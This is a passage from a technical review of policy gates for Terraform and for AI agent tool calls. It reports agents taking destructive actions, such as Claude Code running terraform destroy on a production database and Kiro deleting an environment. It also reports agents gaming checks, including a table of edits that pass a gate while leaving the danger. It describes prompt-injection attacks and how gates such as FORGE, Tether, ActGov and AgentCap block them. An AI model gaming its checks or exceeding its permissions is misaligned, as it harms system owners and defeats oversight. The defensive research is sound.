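This still permits tokens signed with a user's own key, which last at most seven days. It also breaks every program that logs in with the account key, so teams would ask for exceptions. An account used to share research data with the public would be an obvious candidate for one.

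A scanner could also have caught the token when the researcher committed the link to a repository. Microsoft (2023) reports that its scanner did find the link while rescanning the company's public repositories, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. So a rule matched the link, and the failure came afterwards. Rules for secrets in code tend to be inaccurate, so a real finding could easily be dismissed along with the false ones.

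GitHub ran a separate check, supplied by Microsoft, for tokens that led to especially sensitive content, such as disk images and private keys. After the incident, Microsoft expanded the check to cover any token with excessive permissions or an expiry date too far in the future.

### Three cases from 2025

In January 2025 Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could query without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories and secret keys. Gates handle this kind of flaw best. The network rule in the section on written standards, which lets outsiders in only on ports 80 and 443, would have rejected any plan that opened the ports this database used, 8123 and 9000. An outside scan can't show whether there was such a plan. Somebody may have opened the ports through a pipeline, by hand, or by starting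 the database on a machine that was already open. The missing password is a setting inside the database software, so a plan might not show it.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an attack on the link between a pipeline and a cloud. Many companies trust their pipeline provider's identity service to identify a job, which can then take on a cloud role without a stored permanent key. The attackers started on a developer's machine, used a language model to help collect credentials, and abused this trust to gain full administrator access in less than 72 hours.

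The cloud side of such a link is an ordinary role, which can appear in a plan. A rule could require the role to trust only one named repository and forbid it from granting administrator rights. Restricting trust to one repository doesn't help if the attacker can already change that repository. Forbidding the role from granting administrator rights would probably have slowed the attackers down, but a pipeline that manages access permissions needs some power to grant them, so its team would apply for a waiver.

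A gate could have done much less to prevent the theft of data through Salesloft Drift, an application that companies connect to their Salesforce customer records. Attackers used compromised access tokens associated with Drift to export records in bulk from its customers' Salesforce accounts. The customers had approved the integration, usually inside Salesforce and outside any infrastructure pipeline, and it worked as intended until somebody else held the tokens, so there was no recent faulty change for a gate to block. Google Cloud recommends restricting how much data each outside application may read, which would limit the loss. The European Commission breach raises the same difficulty, since the attackers got in through a compromised scanner.

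| Flaw | Main obstacle | Rule needed | Would a gate have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One's firewall settings | Probably not in the plan | A check on ModSecurity's own files | Probably not |
| Capital One's role | Unclear whether a gate would have seen it, or the bank enforced the result | No role may read every bucket | Possibly, by limiting the theft |
| Microsoft's token, when created | No event or object to check | Storage accounts refuse key-signed tokens | Only through a rule on the account |
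| Microsoft's token, when published | Finding dismissed as false | No access tokens in public code | Yes, if somebody had believed the finding |
| DeepSeek's open database | Unclear how the ports were opened | No outside traffic except on web ports | Probably, if the change went through a gate |
| Trust between pipeline and cloud | Pipelines need broad powers | Trust one repository; grant no administrator rights | Possibly, by slowing the attackers |
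| Salesloft Drift | No faulty infrastructure change by the victims | Limits on what outside applications may read | No |

A "yes" in this table means only that the gate would have closed the path used in that breach. Thompson was looking for any vulnerable company, so closing that path would probably have protected Capital One without hindering Thompson much. But a group targeting a specific victim will look for another way in.

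### The advantage of hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. It affects every entry in the "rule needed" column, even those that sound most obvious. Before the breach, the rule about reading every bucket was one of hundreds of sensible rules a security team might have written, and nothing marked it as the one that would matter.

One rule that teams now write because of breaches like Capital One's could not have existed beforehand. Amazon's internal credential service used to answer any simple request from the server, including one that an attacker had relayed through a firewall. In November 2019, four months after the breach became public, Amazon introduced a version that requires an extra step. A Terraform rule can now require that version with a single comparison. Someone who runs today's rules on a reconstruction of the 2019 configuration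 would see that comparison fail and might conclude that policy as code would have prevented the breach.

People also disagree about how foreseeable the attack was. The customers suing Capital One say that tricking a server into relaying requests was a well-known tactic, while the Cloud Security Alliance describes the attack as previously unexplored. Both can be partly right, because the general tactic was old but had not been used in a large cloud theft before. But both made these claims after the breach, and the customers' case depends on the attack having been foreseeable.

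The complaint against Thompson also states that the WAF role did not normally list buckets, so its permission to do so was probably unnecessary. A team could have discovered this by comparing the role's permissions with the activity logs. A gate that reads only the plan could not have found it. Without hindsight, the team would also have had to think of checking this role among all the others.

A fairer test would use only rules that existed before the breach. Researchers could take the version of a public rule set from the month before, run it on a reconstruction of the victim's configuration, and count how many other alerts it raises. The team would probably have dealt with the decisive alert if it was one of three, but one alert among 400 is much weaker evidence that the rules would have prevented the breach. Researchers should also run the same rules on harmless configurations, because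 a rule that blocks everything would count as preventing every breach in the table.

Choosing cases from the news also introduces a bias in the other direction, which can make gates look less useful than they are. When a gate blocks an open database, there is no breach to investigate, so a list of famous breaches contains only failures.

### How many incidents begin with a misconfiguration

Aggregate figures avoid the problem of choosing cases, but they vary widely. Google Cloud publishes one set for incidents on its own platform and another for cases that Mandiant, its incident-response business, handled across major cloud and online-software platforms. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers breaches of all kinds, in the cloud or elsewhere.

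| Figures | What they count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, first half of 2025 | Misconfiguration as the way in | 29.4% |
| Google Cloud, second half of 2025 | Misconfiguration as the way in | 21% |
| Mandiant cases, second half of 2025 | Misconfiguration as the way in | 7% |
| Verizon, 2026 edition | "Miscellaneous Errors" | 8% |

Recorded Future's *Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2025), by contrast, states that attackers who target clouds rely "mainly" on misconfigurations and coercion to get in. It bases this on a review of attack methods, which shows what attackers try but not how often each method succeeds.

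The figures vary partly because their definitions differ. Google Cloud counts exposed interfaces (4.9% in the second half of 2025) and weak or absent credentials (27.2%) separately from misconfiguration. Counting all three as configuration mistakes gives 53% instead of 21% for that period, and 88% for the first half of the year. Verizon's category includes other kinds of human error besides misconfiguration.

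Many incidents also fit several categories. The Capital One breach could count as a misconfigured firewall, a tricked application or stolen credentials, depending on which step the analyst treats as the start. Attackers got in through some kind of identity problem in 83% of Mandiant's cases, and some of the accounts involved presumably had permissions that a rule could have narrowed.

The samples differ too. Google Cloud's figures include attackers who scan for any weak machine and use it to mine cryptocurrency, and the company warns that the figures cover only a subset of activity and may not represent all customers. Mandiant's clients are organisations that called in specialist help or pay for it, and in 73% of their cases the attackers were after data. Mandiant's 7% is probably more relevant to a company worried about data theft, and Google Cloud's 21% to one that runs many small public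 servers.

These percentages don't measure how many incidents a gate could prevent. Mandiant's misconfiguration cases include poorly secured interfaces and code repositories, which an infrastructure plan may not describe. But a rule limiting a role's permissions can reduce the damage from a stolen password, even though these figures count such incidents under credentials. Google Cloud notes that attackers reached unpatched software through overly permissive firewall rules, so a rule on network access might have stopped some of the incidents the company attributes to software flaws.

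### Whether incidents fall after companies adopt gates

Google Cloud suggests that automated guardrails help explain why the share of misconfiguration fell from 29.4% to 21%. The share had already dropped by about five percentage points from the second half of 2024, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons*. Verizon also reported a decline in errors, from 25% in its 2024 report to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026.

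But misconfiguration's share of incidents can fall even if the number it causes doesn't. If it caused as many incidents in both halves of 2025, a 40% rise in the total would cut its share from 29.4% to 21%. Such a rise is plausible, because attacks through flaws in third-party software went from 2.9% of incidents to 44.5%. Attackers may have found these flaws easier to exploit. "Automated guardrails" could also mean safer defaults set by the cloud provider, which protect customers who have never written a rule.

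None of these figures compares the same companies before and after they adopted a gate, so they can't show that gates reduce breaches. A useful study would follow companies that introduced mandatory rules at different times and compare each one's incidents with those of similar companies that hadn't yet done so. Breaches are rare, so the study would need many companies, and those that adopt gates probably improve their passwords, logging and staff training in the same years. Counting exposed databases or roles with excessive permissions would be more practical, since outsiders or auditors can find these even if nobody has attacked them. Researchers could also have a company apply a new rule to a random half of its accounts and compare the live settings in both halves six months later.

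## AI agents that write infrastructure code

A Terraform plan doesn't record who wrote the files behind it. If an AI agent (a language model that runs tools in a loop and reads their output) adds a server without an "Env" tag, the plan has the same entry as it would for a person's edit, and the Rego rule produces the same message. A company that lets agents propose ordinary infrastructure code can therefore keep its rules, tests and enforcement levels, but they will have the same gaps, such as unknown values and dangerous paths that run through several teams' resources.

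Each change is likely to get less human attention. HashiCorp argues that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to verifying and approving it, but it sells tools for this purpose and offers no measurements. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of changes contain a dangerous fault and the gate catches half of them. With 100 changes a month and reviewers who catch 80% of the rest, one fault gets through every two months on average. With 1,000 changes a month and reviewers who skim and catch only 20%, 20 faults get through every month, which is 40 times as many faults from 10 times as many changes.

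Advisory rules lose most of their value when people stop reading the notices they produce. A team can pass these notices to the agent, which may act on them more reliably than a busy engineer would.

### Valid Terraform and secure Terraform

How often agents introduce faults depends partly on what the prompt asks for. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, had seven models write Terraform for 17 tasks involving storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks on Amazon's cloud. One prompt didn't mention security, another gave general advice such as encrypting data, and the most detailed listed Checkov and Trivy checks with the settings they require. They tested each prompt with and without a worked example, which made little difference to security. With five runs of each version per task, each model produced 510 configurations.

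A configuration counted as valid if it passed `terraform validate`, which checks the files against the fields each provider accepts. It passed Trivy if the scanner found nothing of medium severity or worse, and passed Checkov only if no check failed at all. The last two columns cover valid configurations written from the most detailed prompt:

| Model | Valid, all prompts | Passed Trivy | Passed Checkov |
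|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80% | 93% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 79% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 16% | 1% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 78% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 49% | 7% | 0% |

The other two models produced too few valid files for a useful comparison. When the prompt didn't mention security, none of the files from the three large models passed Checkov, and at most five from each passed Trivy.

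The Checkov column makes the code look worse than it is, because the two most common failures were buckets without event notifications and buckets without a copy in another region, and plenty of safe buckets have neither. Trivy's results probably reflect real danger more closely. The models are also older than today's strongest ones. Still, WizardCoder produced valid code at a high rate but almost no secure code, so passing `terraform validate` alone is very little evidence that an agent's code is secure.

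### Changing infrastructure that already exists

Much real work involves editing an existing codebase. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 such tasks for Amazon's Cloud Development Kit, which lets engineers describe infrastructure in languages such as Python. The model receives the whole codebase, about ten files on average, and an instruction, such as to add a web interface that passes requests to an existing program. Unit tests then check the deployment template that the edited code generates.

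Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the first attempt, completing 34% of the tasks. With a second attempt after feedback, it reached 44% if the feedback contained only basic error messages and 64% if it contained the full test output. Tarasova and colleagues warn that the full output often includes the expected values, so a model can copy them without understanding the problem. All 20 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the 34% is a poor guide to current models. The warning about feedback still applies, because a policy gate's messages also often name the required setting.

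### Revising until the gate passes

An agent that reads "aws_instance.web has no Env tag" can add `Env = "test"`, as the rule's author wanted. It can also add an empty tag, which passes as well. Other rules described earlier leave similar openings:

| What the rule blocks | Edit that passes but leaves the danger | Edit that passes but removes the feature |
|---|---|---|
| `associate_public_ip_address = true` | Delete the line, so that the value becomes unknown | Delete the server |
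| Traffic from `0.0.0.0/0` | Allow `0.0.0.0/1` and `128.0.0.0/1` | Delete the entry that lets customers in |
| An unencrypted disk | Add a comment that disables the check | Delete the disk |

An agent can get a dangerous change past a policy gate without intending to deceive anyone. People do this too, but an agent can try many versions in a few minutes and stop at the first that passes. Suppose each new version is still dangerous and has a 5% chance of passing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an agent that reads the error messages may find a gap sooner or fix the fault properly.

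There is little direct evidence of how often AI agents clear a policy finding without removing the danger behind it. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) gave three models a Terraform file with one Checkov finding and allowed one attempt to repair it. The finding disappeared in 83% to 90% of cases. For each model, reviewers examined 14 repairs to real projects for which Terraform could produce a comparable plan. They judged that 8 to 10 of the 14 had cleared the finding but left the danger, usually by moving a wildcard permission to a place the check didn't cover.

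There are good reasons to doubt this result. For the model that Alsaid and colleagues studied most closely, nine of the ten cases involve one check, CKV2_AWS_11, which they describe as a test for wildcard permissions. Vargas and colleagues say the same check is for flow logs, which record traffic in a private network. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* describes a rule with a matching number the same way. If these two sources are right, the surviving wildcards don't show that the models evaded this check. Also, when Alsaid and colleagues added supporting files so that more of the real projects could produce a plan, the reviewers found no such case among 31 repairs.

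### Repairs with verification

*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested repair loops on 70 faulty files from Checkov's own test suite, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes. A repair counts as verified if the file still parses, the original finding is gone, and no new Checkov rule fails. If a repair fails this check, the model receives the results and can retry up to twice.

In one example, a server's disk was unencrypted, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned off the server's public address instead. The loop reported that the finding was still there, and the second attempt added `encrypted = true`. The table shows the share of verified repairs for the Terraform files:

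| Model | One attempt, told which rule failed | Up to three attempts, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42% | 70% |

A vaguer prompt that only asked the model to fix the security problem did better on a single attempt (44% to 50%). Chauhan suggests that naming the rule made the models overlook the same fault elsewhere in the file. The Kubernetes files were easier, and both Claude models repaired all 20 on the first attempt.

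A "verified" repair may still have broken the service, because deleting the server would also pass all three tests. Chauhan measures how many lines each repair changes but doesn't reject large changes. The doubt is greatest for findings about public exposure, because removing whatever is exposed is an easy way to clear them. The verified share for these findings rose from 17% with the vaguer prompt to 94% with feedback, but somebody would have to read the repairs to know how many kept the service working.

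### Evidence that feedback improves the code

The case for feedback is stronger when the rules also check that the infrastructure does what was requested. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) used 186 requests for infrastructure on Amazon's cloud. Each had its own Rego policy to check whether the plan met the request, so deleting the requested feature would normally make the plan fail. GPT-4o, with access to documentation, passed 70% of the tasks on the first attempt and 84% with up to three retries.

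When GPT-4o could also read the Rego policy, it passed 93%, and the number of plans that failed only the policy dropped from 14 to 3. Jouini concludes that most of those failures occurred because the request hadn't mentioned everything the policy tested. This is a good reason to show agents the rules, but a model that can read a rule can also write code that satisfies only that rule, which would also raise the pass rate.

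Scanner feedback also helped in Vargas and colleagues' benchmark. After one round of feedback, the share of GPT-5.4's valid configurations that passed Trivy rose from 18% to 61%. WizardCoder's share rose from 0.5% to 42%, but its valid configurations fell from 397 to 171, so many of its revisions seem to have broken the code.

Most of the benefit from retries comes early. In Jouini's test, 83% of GPT-4o's tasks passed within two attempts, and nearly all the others used up their retries without passing. Chauhan found that a third attempt added only about two percentage points. A team could therefore stop an agent after two or three attempts and send the change to a person. This would lose few real repairs and give the agent fewer chances to find a gap in the rules by chance.

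The reviewer should see the agent's first plan beside its last one. If the gate flagged a disk that is missing from the last plan, the comparison shows the removal, while the last plan alone may look compliant. The team can also run a second scanner whose findings the agent never sees, and require a person to approve any new comment that disables a check.

### HashiCorp's design for agents

In 2026 HashiCorp published a design for using agents with HCP Terraform. It is a vendor's account of its own product, with no data on how well the design works. Its principle is that an agent may propose changes and trigger runs but may not approve them:

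1. The agent writes Terraform on a separate branch and tests it in a sandbox, using an identity limited to one project.
2. A person approves the merge into a protected branch, which starts the production run.
3. HCP Terraform computes the plan and evaluates the policies. A failed mandatory policy stops the run, and an agent without permission to override or administer policies can't change that.
4. Once somebody has approved the apply, Terraform carries out the plan with temporary cloud credentials that expire when the run ends.

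The strength of the third step depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that runs with an administrator's token has the administrator's override rights. According to InfoQ's *HCP Terraform Positions Itself as the Control Plane for AI-Driven Infrastructure*, a competing agent, Pulumi Neo, works within the permissions of the user who started it, so its limits vary by user.

HashiCorp also states that the agent never holds cloud secrets, but an agent that can trigger a plan could still expose a workspace's credentials through an `external` data source, either by mistake or by following hostile instructions in a file. Read-only credentials for planning and an allowlist of providers are therefore as important here as the policies.

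HashiCorp rightly says that an agent's own checks are not a control, because an agent can reason its way to a wrong change that passes them. A policy check on the platform is harder to tamper with, but it doesn't remove the retry problem, because the agent in HashiCorp's design reads the result of each run and tries again.

### Two destructive incidents

On 26 February 2026 the coding agent Claude Code deleted the production systems of DataTalks.Club, a site for data engineering courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, in the newsletter alexeyondata. Grigorev was adding a new website to the Terraform configuration that ran the course site. Claude had advised him to keep the two separate, but he wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month by combining them.

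Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform planned to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the apply, and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer, and the agent replaced the current state file with the one from that folder. The agent then ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything the state file lists. This deleted the real database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with its automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that customers can't see and restored the database a day later.

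Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. A limit on how many resources a plan can create might have stopped the first apply. The earlier rule against deleting an `aws_db_instance` would have caught the second command, because `terraform destroy` also computes a plan. But the agent ran both commands directly from the laptop, where there was no gate, so blocking them would have required a gate on the agent's own commands.

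Deletion protection on Amazon's side would have blocked the deletion even in that case, unless the agent had turned it off. Grigorev has since enabled it, moved the state file to shared storage and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Grigorev also no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and reads every plan.

The cause of the second case is disputed. In December 2025, an Amazon service that customers use to track their cloud spending failed for 13 hours. The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times report based on four unnamed people, writes that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon also says the outage affected one service in one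 of its 39 regions, according to TechTarget.

Both accounts can be true, since an agent's bad choice does damage only if its permissions allow it. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro normally needed approval from two people but had inherited its operator's elevated permissions. So the right rule seems to have existed but not to have applied to the agent. A plan rule against replacing production resources would have helped only if Kiro made its changes through a plan, which is unclear from the reports. A service control policy that reserved such deletions for a pipeline role would also have covered direct requests, as long as neither Kiro nor its operator could use that role.

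## Rule-based gates on the actions of AI agents

When an agent writes Terraform, a gate can check the resulting plan, but most other agent actions have no such preview. An agent that answers email, edits files or runs commands acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function, command or service. The software that hosts the agent carries out each call, so a gate can check the call before it runs. The NOMOS compiler built gates of this kind for customer-service agents, and AWS offers one that checks every tool call routed through its gateway against policies written in Cedar.

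### Four premises

The argument for carrying the method over from infrastructure to agents has four premises:

1. Every action passes through the gate.
2. The description that the gate reads settles what the action will do.
3. Rules can state harm in terms of that description.
4. The rules are right.

If all four hold, the gate stops every harmful action. None of them holds perfectly even for infrastructure, but they fail in different places for agents:

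| Premise | Terraform plan | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| Every action passes the gate | Fails when people use the console or another tool | Can hold if the host program is the agent's only way to act |
| The description settles the effect | Mostly holds, apart from unknown values and hidden side effects | Holds for narrow tools, fails for a command line |
| Rules can state harm | Holds for settings, fails for need and purpose | Holds for recipients and amounts, often fails for what a message says |
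| The rules are right | Authors can test them on past plans in a fixed format | Harder to test, because the right action depends on each user's request |

Agents could be easier to gate than engineers, because an engineer can open a web console, whereas an agent has only the tools its host program provides. But Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) point out in *AGENTAO* that those tools can come from plugins, outside servers and other agents, and that the gate has to cover each source. The agent that deleted the DataTalks.Club database ran on a laptop with no gate.

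Whether the description settles the effect depends on the kind of tool, as one rule applied to two kinds of tool shows.

### One rule over typed tools

In *Tether*'s example, a company keeps an inventory of its servers in `data/servers.csv`. An agent may read the file for local checks and upload status reports to GitHub, but it must not send out data copied from the inventory.

Suppose the agent has typed tools, each of which does one thing and has named fields, such as a copy tool with a source and a destination. It makes three calls:

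1. Upload `scratch/report.txt` to `api.github.com`.
2. Copy `data/servers.csv` to `scratch/report.txt`.
3. Upload `scratch/report.txt` to `api.github.com`.

The gate should allow one of the two identical uploads and block the other. An ordinary Cedar policy evaluates each call separately, so it must return the same decision for both. The gate needs some record of what happened between them.

A gate could search a log of earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a language that extends Cedar with this ability. A Dogwood rule can forbid uploading a file if an earlier call copied the inventory to it and nothing has rewritten the file since. By default, the rule applies only to copies made in the past 24 hours. It covers only direct copies. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that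 to the file it uploads, catching the upload takes another rule that links the two copies. With m tools that can copy data and chains of up to k copies, covering every chain takes m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. Three such tools and chains of up to four copies require 120.

The gate could instead keep a label for each file, which is Tether's method:

```
copy(a, b):       label(b) becomes label(a)
upload(a, host):  block if label(a) is "sensitive"
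```

The inventory starts as sensitive and the report as public. Copying the inventory to the report makes the report sensitive, so the gate blocks the second upload. Every copy passes the label on, however long the chain. If the agent copies a public template to another file and uploads that file, the gate still allows it. These labels follow copied files exactly because each typed call names its source and destination.

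### The same rule over a command line

Coding agents often have a general tool that runs any command. Its only field is a piece of text, and the copy now looks like this:

```
cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt
```

A rule can search the log for `cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt`, but `cat data/servers.csv > scratch/report.txt` has the same effect. Running `python3 check.py` might also copy the file, depending on what the script contains, so the text of a command isn't always enough to determine what it will do.

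Tether creates the missing preview by running each command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system. It records the requests that the command's programs make to the operating system and holds outgoing network traffic at a proxy. It then translates these observations into eleven kinds of action, such as copying or uploading a file, and checks them against the label rules. If every action passes, Tether keeps the changes and forwards the traffic. Otherwise it discards both. This resembles a saved Terraform plan, except that the effects have already happened in the disposable layer, so fewer values can be unknown. A disadvantage compared with a Terraform plan is that if a command makes two network requests and only the second breaks a rule, Tether may already have forwarded the first.

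The preview is only an approximation. The operating system's records show that a program read one file and later wrote another, but not whether any data moved between them. Tether assumes that data did move. If a script reads the inventory and writes "all checks passed" in the report, Tether treats the report as sensitive and blocks the upload.

The assumption is more restrictive when a command prints a file's contents, because the output enters the agent's context (the text the language model works from). Anything the agent writes afterwards could contain the data. Under the paper's fuller version of the policy, an agent that has read the inventory can no longer upload anything to GitHub, even the harmless reports the user wanted.

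AWS has also tried removing the open command line. *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* presents Rex, a runtime whose scripts can access the system only through operations that Rex provides. Rex checks each operation against a Cedar policy. With Rex, an operation's description again determines its effect, but an agent can do only what somebody has built an operation for.

Tether's developers tested it by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering. Tether blocked all 344 runs that contained an attack and 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Fifty of those 74 involved unrequested edits to protected system files, which a cautious owner might have wanted to block. Another 17 involved commands, such as a search of the whole disk, that open secret files whether or not anyone uses the contents.

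The perfect score should be discounted for two reasons. The test included only runs in which Tether could model every action, so it left out runs that involved background programs or databases. The developers also refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones, so the policy is partly tuned to the test.

They also proved seven properties of the policy. One is that no permitted sequence of actions, however long, brings secret data into the agent's context. The proof covers the eleven kinds of action, so it applies to real commands only if Tether translates them correctly.

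### Tracking everything that influenced an action

File labels are less useful when an agent reads a document and then writes an email in its own words. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a gate called FORGE for such cases. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains a prompt injection, which is text that the agent may mistake for an instruction, in this case to send internal data to an outsider.

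FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, with arrows to the later events that each may have influenced. A language model's next message could draw on anything in its history, so FORGE adds an arrow from every earlier message that the model received. Authors write the rules in Datalog, the language on which Rego is based:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).

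Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event. Two similar rules define `HasSecret`. The last rule blocks an action that sends something outside the company if both untrusted input and secret data may have influenced it. The tainted document can be any number of steps before the action.

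This rule blocks the attack, but it also blocks a harmless email if the agent has read both kinds of material beforehand. Palumbo and colleagues measured the cost of such caution on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks with attacks hidden in the tool results. It has 97 tasks, and they also ran 949 attacked versions. All the agents in this comparison, which used GPT-4o, had a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of results:

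| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model chooses which tools each task may use | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, no consequential actions after untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, checks on each action and its arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The policy in the last row checks whether the user requested the effect and whether the recipient or target came from an acceptable source. It completed nearly twice as many tasks as the stricter policy with almost the same protection. Compared with only limiting the tools, it prevented another 2.2% of attacks but left another 10.9% of tasks incomplete. That tradeoff is worthwhile for an agent that can move money, but perhaps not for one that only books meeting rooms.

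FORGE guarantees that no action breaks the policy as long as FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and keeps a faithful record of events. These two conditions are practical versions of the first two premises, and a tool that bypasses FORGE's recording violates both.

A gate can help agents complete more tasks. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, FORGE raised the average share of completed airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%. The airline's rules were part of the task, so an agent that broke one often failed the customer too. FORGE explained each refusal, so the agent had a chance to correct itself. However, one of the three models did slightly worse with the gate.

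### A language model that only fills in a form

Ordinary code can't easily establish some facts that a rule needs, such as whether the user or a stranger's email supplied the name of a payee. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for these facts but doesn't let it decide whether to allow the call. The model chooses from a fixed list, which for the source of an argument includes "explicit user target", "untrusted injected content" and "unknown". Code fills in the facts it can compute, such as whether the agent has already made a payment, and combines them with the model's choices.

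Three layers of rules then determine whether the action is allowed. One limits the agent to the tools and resources that the user's task needs, another forbids certain actions regardless of the task, and a third requires approval or escalation in uncertain cases. The language model GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds from tool descriptions, harmless tasks and known attacks, and people reviewed them. A solver checked each draft against stated safety properties.

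The solver's result covers every combination of facts on the form, but it doesn't show that the model filled in the form correctly. If the model marks a stranger's account number as the user's own choice, the gate will apply the rules correctly to a false fact. The model also has to read the attacker's text to fill in the form. Choosing one of six labels leaves less room for error than judging a whole action, though Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the model chose the wrong label.

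With ActGov, no attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against any of four models, while 3.1% to 6.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence. The share of harmless tasks that the agents completed fell by 4 to 14 percentage points. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents often have to act on information from third parties, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded with ActGov, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without a defence. The share of harmless tasks completed fell by 0 to 17 percentage points.

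Each set of rules suited only the benchmark it was developed on. An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 77% of AgentDyn's harmless tasks without a gate, 60% with rules developed on AgentDyn, and 10% with rules developed on AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded with the AgentDojo rules either, because they deny by default and covered few of the actions the agent needed for legitimate tasks. A company whose agents take on new kinds of work every month would probably have to keep revising such rules.

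### Permission for one call at a time

Agents often hold the same permissions for a whole session, so an injected instruction can use whatever the agent could use. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, replace standing permissions with tokens, signed records that each grant a narrow permission for a short time. Their sample policy for an agent that pays bills includes these conditions:

- A token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment.
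- The agent must already hold a valid permission to read the account balance.
- The recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request, and not only in a document that the agent has read.
- The agent can't hold the token together with certain other permissions in the same session.

The last condition addresses dangerous combinations of permissions. For example, a customer-service policy prevents an agent from having access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside at the same time. Someone still has to think of each dangerous pair, but a program called the surface analyser lists the combinations a policy permits, so the author can look for any that should be forbidden. In the customer-service policy, it also found a permission to delete customers that no agent could obtain, because one rule required the agent to hold another permission first and a second rule forbade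 holding both.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent. Each refusal cuts the score by 30%, and an agent whose score falls below 0.3 loses all its permissions. An agent that starts at 0.8 drops to 0.27 after three refusals. This limits how long an agent can keep revising a call to get it past the gate, but an agent that makes three honest mistakes in a row also loses its permissions.

On AgentDojo, AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 attacks on tool-using agents, the rates fell from 23.2% to 8.6% and from 12.0% to zero, respectively. Some of the remaining attacks targeted only the agent's written answer, which the gate doesn't check. In the others, the gate enforced the policy as written, but the policy left an argument unprotected or failed to mark a field as untrusted.

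### Harm prevented, tasks lost and delay

| Gate and test | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Harmless tasks lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1%, 0.9% | 21.2 points | Average run 7.7 seconds instead of 5.9 |
| ActGov, AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.1%, 0% | 12.3 points | No figure |
| ActGov, AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.6%, 0.7% | 16.7 points | No figure |
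| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 3.1 points | Under 0.2 milliseconds per check |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 7.2 points | Under 0.2 milliseconds per check |
| Tether, two coding benchmarks | Blocked all 344 | Blocked 4.7% of harmless runs | No figure; tracing slowed the tests |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems. With no defence, 25.2% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in Palumbo and colleagues' tests and 45.6% in Suresh and Gao's, so the two teams' setups must have differed. Tether's figure for harmless runs isn't comparable with the others either, because it comes from a replay, where the agent can't respond to a block by finding another way to finish. Except in one small trial of Tether, the attacks did not adapt to the gate, so the results give little indication of how well the gates would stop an attacker who has studied the rules.

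Evaluating a rule takes almost no time. FORGE's median check took less than a millisecond on τ²-Bench, but the average AgentDojo run took 30% longer with FORGE, partly because an agent needs more steps after a refusal. ActGov probably adds more delay per check, since it may have to wait for a language model to fill in the form.

### Rules compared with a model as judge

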